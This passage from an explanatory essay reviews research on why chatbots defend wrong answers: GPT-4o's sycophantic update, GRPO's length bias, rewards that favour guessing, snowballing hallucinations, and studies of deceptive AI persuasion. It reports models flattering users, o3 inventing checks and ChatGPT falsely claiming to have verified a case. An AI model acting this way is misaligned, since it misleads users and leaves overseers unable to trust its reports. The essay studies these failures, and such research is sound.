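The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company also says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

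This shows that rewarding approval can change a chatbot that millions of people use, in ways its developer doesn't notice before release. It is weaker evidence that rewarding approval makes errors more convincing, because OpenAI described a model that was too agreeable and emotional, not one that argued better for false answers.

Raters and users are also less distinct than the critics suggest. People who vote on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, and Wen and colleagues built their general reward model from those votes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such people reward agreement more than independent raters do, because someone who has a misconception will tend to favour the answer that shares it. Developers could test this by asking both the people who wrote the questions and strangers to rate the same answers.

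Users also have an advantage over most paid raters because they sometimes act on the answer. A programmer who gives a thumbs-down because the code crashed has checked it more thoroughly than a rater who only read it. Companies could make more use of this by asking for ratings a day or a week later, though fewer people would probably respond.

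## The view that rewarding correct final answers makes wrong ones longer

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program checks the final answer, so a long or confident explanation can't earn more reward by impressing a human rater. But a widely used algorithm for this training spreads the reward over an answer in a way that may teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Wrong answers could then look more thorough than right ones.

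### How GRPO scores an answer

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO then works out how far each answer was above or below the group's average. This score is the answer's advantage:

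$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of four answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

The checker can't tell which step of an answer went wrong, so GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. Training then adjusts the model to increase the average, over all the sampled answers, of

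$$\hat A_i\times\frac{\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,L_i}}{L_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The full formula also limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. The division by $L_i$ is the important part for length.

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty is 0.01 per token when spread over 100 tokens, but only 0.001 when spread over 1,000. A model that has already made a mistake in a calculation can state the wrong result immediately, or write "wait" and continue for another 900 tokens before stating it. Both answers fail the check, but the penalty on the words that end the short answer is ten times the penalty on "wait". Training therefore makes the model relatively more likely to continue, so its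 wrong answers get longer. When it is right, the model learns to be brief, because each token of a 100-token answer gets ten times as much encouragement as each token of a 1,000-token one.

### The diagnosis and the correction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias at a time when many researchers saw longer answers as a sign of better reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, had written longer and longer answers as its training went on. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the division by length might explain part of the increase. When they worked out the formula for maximising the expected reward, neither the length nor the standard deviation belonged in it. (Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right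 or nearly always gets wrong.)

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With this change, "wait" and the words that end the answer in the example above would get the same penalty. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition maths questions with each method. Answers grew longer under both, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. On test questions, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy.

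This is good evidence that the algorithm affects the length of wrong answers, since the model and the questions were the same. But the correction changed two things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from dividing by length.

The same problem occurs outside GRPO, in code for an older algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Its formula has no division by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided by length. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text has the same fixed length.

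### Later work on the bias

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, found a similar pattern with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. As they trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its right answers stayed about the same length, while its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When they trained the model only on its right answers, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length, which suggests that the penalties on wrong answers cause the lengthening.

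Puzzle difficulty may also explain the pattern. Wrong answers became less common during training, so those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which may need more working. The model trained only on right answers solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 71.4% for the GRPO model, so its mistakes would have included more of the easier puzzles.

The effect also depends on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO's division by length made training unstable in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and left its wrong answers much longer than its right ones. A model that had already learned to reason at length from R1's outputs trained stably, probably because its answers to the same question varied less in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was about 45% of their average,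 against 110% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If all the answers to a question were equally long, dividing by length would favour none of them.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) agree that the bias exists, but say its effect on GRPO training is "not very significant", because right and wrong answers usually pull the model about equally hard in opposite directions. They argue that the effect is stronger in a related algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), because its limits on each round of training discard more of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The pull towards short right answers is then stronger, so answers become shorter overall. When the researchers removed the bias from GSPO, average answers grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another.

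So the same division by length can make a model's answers shorter on average. But the argument about GRPO is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average may hardly change if right answers become shorter while wrong ones become longer. Length would mislead readers most in that case. Liu, Yin and colleagues don't report separate lengths for right and wrong answers, which would be needed to rule this out.

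Researchers also still disagree about the correction. *Falcon Perception-HD*, a 2026 paper on training models to perceive crowded images, favours the constant proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues. Other developers average over all the tokens in a group, which gives every token equal weight. But Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, point out that if wrong answers are longer, they then influence training more than right answers do. In their tests, averaging over all tokens worked better for one model and GRPO's original method for another. They propose averaging over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers of each kind.

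Developers who care mainly about accuracy may have little reason to remove the length bias. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on its wrong answers, once with the bias and once without. The model scored 35.0% on a maths competition with the bias and 33.2% without it.

### How much longer wrong answers become

Two of the papers give lengths for right and wrong answers at different stages of training. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared R1-Zero's answers to 500 maths questions with those of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, compared early and late stages of GRPO training, using the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

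| Model and stage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, before training | 621 characters | 1,039 characters | 1.67 |
| R1-Zero, after training | 4,965 characters | 8,206 characters | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, early in GRPO training | 211.6 tokens | 281.2 tokens | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, late in GRPO training | 212.0 tokens | 295.3 tokens | 1.39 |

R1-Zero's right and wrong answers both became about eight times longer, so the ratio of wrong-answer length to right-answer length barely changed. This is surprising if the length bias was a major cause, since it should have lengthened wrong answers more. Training had also corrected most of the earlier mistakes, so the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably unusually hard, which should have raised the ratio too. However, the averages leave out answers that reached the length limit. If many of those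 were wrong, the true ratio after training would be higher.

The figures for Qwen2.5-3B fit the theory better, because only the wrong answers became longer. But they grew by just 14 tokens, or 5%. The model gets about 81% of GSM8K questions right after GRPO training, so with one answer per question, the average would cover only about 20 wrong answers. A single answer 280 tokens longer than the others could account for the whole increase.

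*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) reports even smaller differences. It tests a modified version of GRPO that penalises long wrong answers more heavily. In one model, wrong answers averaged 747.7 tokens under ordinary GRPO and 738.9 under the modified version, a difference of about 1%. In another, they averaged 781.4 and 759.4, a difference of about 3%.

The formula favours longer wrong answers, and some small models write much longer ones after GRPO training. But the published averages suggest that the effect is often slight, and R1-Zero's enormous increase in length seems to have had a different main cause. Most of the experiments used small open models, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in the most capable chatbots.

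### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Rewarding only correct answers has a simpler effect that doesn't depend on length. It is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in most tests. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores none, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

while "I don't know" always scores 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an honest admission, and even a hopeless guess does no worse. The same holds when a developer uses this scoring as a training reward.

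A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess has an expected score of $p-c(1-p)$, which is above 0 only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model would do better to say it doesn't know unless it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests use penalties like this and state them in the instructions.

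The incentive carries over to GRPO. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 16 times. It writes "I don't know" eight times and guesses eight times, and two of the guesses are right. The right guesses each have an advantage of 2.65, while the six wrong guesses and the eight "I don't know" answers each have −0.38. The guesses have an average advantage of +0.38, so training makes the model more likely to guess and less likely to admit ignorance.

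Dividing by length makes this worse. If a model takes 10 tokens to admit that it doesn't know, the penalty is about 0.038 per token, a hundred times the 0.00038 per token for a wrong guess with 1,000 tokens of working. The difference would be smaller for a reasoning model that wrote a long trace before admitting that it didn't know.

Questions that are far too hard have less effect than one might expect. If each guess had only a 1% chance of being right, eight guesses would include a right one less than 8% of the time. Otherwise, every reward would be 0, and the model would learn neither to guess nor to stop guessing. When Mu and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times, only 46.9% of the questions in one popular training set and 27.1% in another got both right and wrong answers.

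An automatic check gives every wrong answer the same score, however well the model argues for it, whereas in training on human approval, raters can prefer one wrong answer to another. Even with an automatic check, a model that learns to guess on moderately hard questions could also guess on those it has almost no chance of getting right.

### Whether the extra length could persuade anyone

If a model guesses where it might have admitted ignorance, readers see more wrong answers, but each one need not be more convincing. The number of people with false beliefs could rise even if the false acceptance rate stayed the same. Longer wrong answers could raise the false acceptance rate, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make readers more confident.

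But readers never see much of the added text. Samineni and colleagues separate an answer into its reasoning trace and its final solution, and attribute the differences in length to the trace. When the trace is hidden or summarised, a solution that took 8,000 characters of reasoning may look much like one that took 600. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, varied the length of explanations that people read.

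A hidden trace might still influence people indirectly. A summary of a long trace may mention more steps, or a user who has waited two minutes may assume the model has been careful. Some open models show the full trace, where phrases such as "let me double-check" may reassure a reader. These phrases are weak evidence that the answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions and compared the answers that contained this kind of self-checking with the rest. For nearly half the questions, the self-checking answers were no more accurate.

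Longer reasoning isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Nohara and colleagues trained versions of the same model to write at different lengths, and accuracy often rose with length only up to a point. On one maths competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens per answer. A version trained without the penalty scored 19.5% and used more than 12,000.

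Harder questions tend to need more reasoning and also lead to more mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest this is why wrong answers are longer on average. If they are right, changing the algorithm would not remove the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a reader who can see the full trace but doesn't know how hard the question is would be misled by treating length as a sign of accuracy.

These papers compare text lengths without testing readers, so they can't show that the bias changes what anyone believes. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with the division by length and one without, and collecting their wrong answers to the same questions. Readers would then judge those answers as a chatbot would display them, with the trace hidden, summarised or shown in full. If the two models' false acceptance rates differed only when readers saw the full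 trace, developers could prevent most of the harm by changing the display.

Wang and colleagues measured an increase of 14 tokens, or roughly ten words, whereas the long and short explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues differed by at least 30 words. Even if users saw every added word, such a small increase would probably make little difference to how many of them believed a wrong answer.

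## The view that a model defends what it has already written

A chatbot may also defend a wrong answer because the answer is part of the text it has to continue. This could happen even in a model that nobody had rewarded for persuading people or writing at length.

### From an answer to the reasons for it

Suppose a user asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, which it is. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% as its first word and "No" 40%, and the software happens to pick "No". The text now contains "No", with nothing to show that "Yes" was more likely. Few texts that begin by saying a number isn't prime go on to say that it is, and most go on to name its factors. The model therefore names some too, although 9,677 has none apart from 1 and itself.

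If the user then asks "How do you know?", the model receives the whole conversation as input, including the "No" and the false factors. It could work the problem out again, because the original question is still there. But a request for reasons seems to assume the answer is right, so the most fitting reply is a reason why 9,677 isn't prime. A user who wanted to check the answer therefore gets more text that agrees with it.

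### Snowballing in early chatbots

GPT-4 once claimed that 9,677 was 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that when they asked GPT-4 in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered that it was not.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of 500 questions, which asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. This is a poor way to answer questions that take several steps to work out, because the model gives its answer before writing any of the steps.

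ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. In one case, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in the new conversation it gave his college as Bowdoin. The researchers call this snowballing, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes more mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided.

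The accuracy figures are a poor measure of the models' general ability. Every number in the prime questions was prime, and the right answer to every senator and flight question was no, so a model biased toward the wrong answer would get nearly everything wrong. The recognition figures have a similar weakness. The right answer to the follow-up question was also no, so a model that tended to say no would have seemed to recognise its false factors. But that tendency can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models had first said yes.

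Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated their errors on the senator questions and reduced their error rate on the flight questions to 30% or less. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers involved snowballing, because a false statement in one step could lead to another in the next.

### What later models do

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, avoid this problem in one kind of test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came up over many turns. They then changed some of the model's earlier totals to wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and this happened even with very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But Qwen3 models with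 reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when the whole history was wrong as when it was right. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to the earlier answers.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations that already contained an uncorrected wrong answer from either the user or the model. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial maths problems and 40% on programming. The wrong answers didn't have to be plausible, since some were random whole numbers between 0 and 100. In tests of this kind on small open models, performance fell by at least a further 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The effect on ordinary questions may be smaller, because the maths test had only 43 problems and the programming test used problems that the model had already failed once.

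A mistake can also take hold within a single reasoning trace. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (July 2026) describes reasoning models that state a false fact partway through their working but get it right when asked about it separately, much as GPT-4 did with the senators. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) planted irrelevant thoughts in models' traces. Large models could identify such thoughts almost perfectly, but they struggled to recover once the thoughts were part of their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model had at least one "aha moment" in which it reconsidered its latest steps, but it never identified that it was working on the wrong question.

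The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that need step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern-matching, the ordinary models recovered more often.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and programming questions with either true or false information added. The false information lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2, which had been the most accurate model with true information. Because the researchers wrote the false information, the test shows how much a false premise can mislead a model, but not whether a model is especially likely to stick to its own answers.

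### When the answer is the model's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested directly whether models stick to what they have already written in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second turn, the model received advice from a fictitious second language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

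In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer during the second turn. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". This experiment wouldn't work on people because, unlike a model, they remember what they have just said even when the text is removed.

Across all three kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high. The researchers call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

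The model could correct an obvious mistake that appeared under its own name, so it wasn't simply copying its earlier answer. The researchers asked it to choose the even number out of two, a very easy task, then replaced its first answer with a wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own right answer. The bias may therefore matter most on questions where the model can't quickly tell whether its answer is wrong.

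The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

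This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, in which any earlier text makes the model more likely to agree with it, because the answer is the same text whoever wrote it. Perhaps models have learned from human writing that people tend to stand by what they have just said and feel freer to disagree with others. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have a drive for self-consistency and use the visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

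### How one model can both hold out and give way

The same study found that Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supportive advice raised it by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer.

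The table applies these average effects to an invented case in which the model starts out 75% confident. There are only two options, so it should switch when its confidence falls below 50%.

| Advice in the second turn | Confidence under Bayes' rule | Model with its answer hidden | Model with its answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Contrary, from an adviser who is right 60% of the time | 67% | 54% | 79% |
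| Contrary, from an adviser who is right 70% of the time | 56% | 27% | 59% |
| Contrary, from an adviser who is right 80% of the time | 43% | near 0% | 32% |

The last column applies to ordinary chats, where the model can see its earlier answers. The model becomes almost certain when nobody contradicts it, and it keeps its answer when either of the two weaker advisers disagrees. When the best adviser disagrees, it switches and ends up less confident in its first answer than it should be. With the 70% adviser, the two errors nearly cancel, so the model's confidence happens to be about right.

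This could explain why chatbots that often give way in tests of sycophancy can also seem stubborn. When a consultant asks GPT-4 to justify a growth figure without offering a different one, the model's earlier text raises its confidence and no contradiction lowers it. But models overreact to contradiction when a user flatly states a different answer.

However, the Gemma experiment only loosely matches the GPT-4 case. Gemma only chose between two letters and wrote no defence of its choice, and a model with a stated accuracy, not a user, contradicted it. GPT-4 also reportedly kept its answer when consultants argued for another brand, which the overreaction to contrary advice doesn't predict.

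### Why added detail is often the weakest part

A chatbot that goes on defending an answer goes on adding claims, and any of them could be false. If ten claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

With 14 such claims, the chance that all of them are true is below half. Claims in a real answer are seldom independent, and the chance is higher if they tend to be true or false together. But a wrong answer has a further problem, because true claims can't prove a false conclusion. Since 9,677 is prime, any logically valid argument that it isn't must contain at least one false statement.

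A claim is also usually less likely to be true in a longer answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths and checked each factual claim against Wikipedia and Google results. About 94.5% of the claims were true in 100-word biographies, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500.

These averages understate how unreliable the extra material is. If the 500-word biographies contained the same facts as the 100-word ones, plus others at the same rate per word, about 10.5% of the added facts were false, nearly twice the 5.5% in the short versions.

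Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, including that early errors lead to later ones. They found that a false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, but the effect had disappeared by the claim after that. They also changed the facts in the opening sentences of biographies, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue the text. The share of true claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, the share was slightly higher than with the original facts.

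Another possibility was that GPT-4o becomes less accurate whenever it has a lot of text to take into account. To test this, the researchers had it write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section stayed around 92.5% accurate, however long the earlier section was.

The evidence instead supported the explanation that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, separately, 400 words about their career, 86.0% of the claims were true. When it divided each 400-word answer between the two topics, 88.3% were true. The total length was the same, but the model didn't have to cover either topic in as much detail. A chatbot that has to keep finding new support for one answer is in a similar position to GPT-4o writing 400 words on a single topic.

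Errors may spread mainly when later text has to justify them, as it does when a user asks the model for reasons. This could explain why the finding that errors barely spread seems to contradict the snowballing experiments. A biography can continue much as before whether it says Ford was born in 1942 or 1943, but a model defending the claim that 9,677 isn't prime has to make up a factor, because the number is prime.

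Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors spread through long answers, and faster in bigger models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The bigger model was still more reliable overall. Its chance of making an unsupported claim was 29% after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one, compared with 74% and about 80% in the smallest model.

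Neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure subject, so they could be false together without one causing the other. Chakrabarti addressed this by steering the model, as it wrote, away from words on which it and a stronger model disagreed unusually sharply. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method held the average disagreement between the two models constant to avoid passing on the stronger model's knowledge, but the choice of words to discourage still depended on the stronger model. All the models had reasoning switched off, and the study didn't cover conversations.

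The same experiments suggest that false details can come with little sign of doubt. A model's uncertainty about its next word rose when it began an unsupported claim, then halved within one word or part of a word. A standard method of detecting made-up claims looks for disagreement among a model's possible answers. In a run of unsupported claims, this method gave weaker warnings for the later claims than for the first.

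### Accounting for reasoning that is gone

Transluce, which caught o3 inventing checks, suggested that reasoning models have an extra difficulty explaining themselves. OpenAI's reasoning models did not receive their reasoning traces from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked o3 how it had reached an answer, it had access to the answer but not the reasoning. Transluce conjectured that the model then had to reconstruct an account of what it had done. It could have replied that its earlier reasoning was unavailable, but it had probably had little training in giving that reply, and a plausible account would fit the conversation better.

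The best evidence for the conjecture is that OpenAI's GPT models made fewer false claims about running code, but training that rewards correct final answers could also explain that difference. Lost traces can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT claimed to have double-checked the *Varghese* case when it had no hidden reasoning to lose. And if a model falsely claims to have run a program in its first reply, its reasoning for that reply is still available.

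Discarding old reasoning may even prevent some mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that past errors did not affect Qwen3's reasoning models partly because the software had removed the earlier reasoning, so the models worked through each turn independently. Removing the earlier conversation also helped non-reasoning models. But when the researchers had non-reasoning models work step by step and kept those steps in the conversation, past errors still led to new ones.

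Current products differ in whether they keep reasoning traces from previous turns. Qwen3's reasoning models work without them, as Sinha and colleagues describe. Anthropic's earlier reasoning models also dropped them, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, keeps them by default. A model that keeps its traces can look back at whether it ran a check, but it may also carry over a mistake that it would have avoided by starting again.

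## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

A chatbot's defence of a wrong answer does harm only if people believe it. Researchers speak of a truth advantage when arguing for a true claim succeeds more often than arguing for a false one. True claims may be easier to argue for because they usually have more evidence behind them, and anyone arguing for a false claim is more likely to contradict themselves. But a persuader who ignores the facts can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

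Experiments have mostly found either that true claims are more persuasive than false ones or that there is no clear difference. Even no difference would be bad for users, because they would find false claims as convincing as true ones.

### Two track records and one wrong answer

Jones and colleagues report the figures that seem to support the claim best. When people got no feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

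These percentages come only from the last of five conversations. In the first four, one adviser had argued for right answers and the other for wrong ones. In the last, both argued for a wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Comparing the percentages therefore tests whether an adviser's track record matters, not whether false claims persuade better than true ones. Only 97 people were in these two groups, and if track records made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive.

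The table shows how often people ended up choosing the model's answer in the last conversation of each experiment. People with feedback found out the right answer after every conversation.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Person was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
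| 3 | Person was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Person was sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Person was sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they relied less on an adviser that kept getting things wrong, but without feedback the adviser's track record made no detectable difference. Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure people in the first experiment sided with an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. But the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had so little confidence in their own answers.

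In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They often resisted the false arguments, yet they were just as willing to believe the same adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

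### When the truth had an advantage

An adviser's record can affect how people receive its next argument, so a fair comparison of true and false claims has to separate the effect of that record from the effect of the claim's truth. Jones and colleagues did this by pooling first conversations, when the adviser had no record yet, with last conversations from the experiments that randomized whether it argued for the right answer. In the 677 of these conversations where a language model disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

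Most of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimated how often the model would persuade people who were 50% or 90% confident in their first answer.

| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the model argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right, so the model argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

The truth advantage is about 1 percentage point when people are 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points when they are 90% confident. It grows almost entirely because people who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident. People who were just as confident but wrong were persuaded almost as easily as people who were unsure, so confidence alone can't explain why those who were right resisted. Perhaps they knew reasons for their answer that the model couldn't explain away.

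This protection is limited. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and in those cases the estimated advantage nearly disappears.

The advantage also depended on having a conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. When they disagreed with it and had no feedback, they accepted true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32%. So something in the discussion helped people tell true answers from false ones, and the right option didn't simply look more plausible once someone had pointed it out.

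Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models instructed to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, presumably because the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

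Concessions explain some of the overall truth advantage, but probably not most of it. Only 12 of the 677 conversations contained one. Without those 12, the overall advantage shrank and fell just short of statistical significance, while the link with confidence became stronger.

Newer models may reveal less when they argue for a false answer. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. It succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a gap that was not quite significant. Human advisers in the same experiment succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, a much larger gap. They were also less persuasive overall, so their larger gap may partly reflect how badly they defended false answers.

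### A quiz with money at stake

Participants in these experiments weren't paid for correct answers, and might have been harder to persuade if they had been. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. Both tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was randomly chosen to be right or wrong for each question.

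People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of that gap reflects what people would have answered anyway. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without Claude's advice, people would have chosen the same answer as Claude about 70% of the time when it was right and about 30% of the time when it was wrong. Claude's advice raised the first rate by about 18 points and the second by about 16.

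Liu and colleagues also report accuracy, which rose by 12.2 points with truthful advice and fell by 15.1 with deceptive advice. The effect on accuracy was therefore slightly larger for deceptive advice, while their other measure shows the opposite. The two measures should agree, since following truthful advice means answering correctly, so neither small difference deserves much weight.

Percentage points are an awkward unit here because a group that is right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70. One solution is to convert each accuracy $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and calculate the factor by which the advice raised or lowered them. The last row, for DeepSeek v3, comes from a follow-up study with a partly different set of questions.

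| Adviser | Accuracy alone | With truthful advice | With deceptive advice | Effect of truthful advice on the odds | Effect of deceptive advice on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | multiplied by 2.0 | divided by 1.9 |
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | multiplied by 1.5 | divided by 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | multiplied by 1.7 | divided by 2.2 |

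By this measure, Claude's truthful advice helped about as much as its deceptive advice hurt, and the same was true of the paid people. DeepSeek's deceptive advice hurt more than its truthful advice helped. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they give little support to the idea that either truth or falsehood is inherently much more persuasive.

People became warier of wrong advice as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when it argued for a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. The rate did not decline significantly when it argued for right answers. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount an adviser they had caught being wrong. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before.

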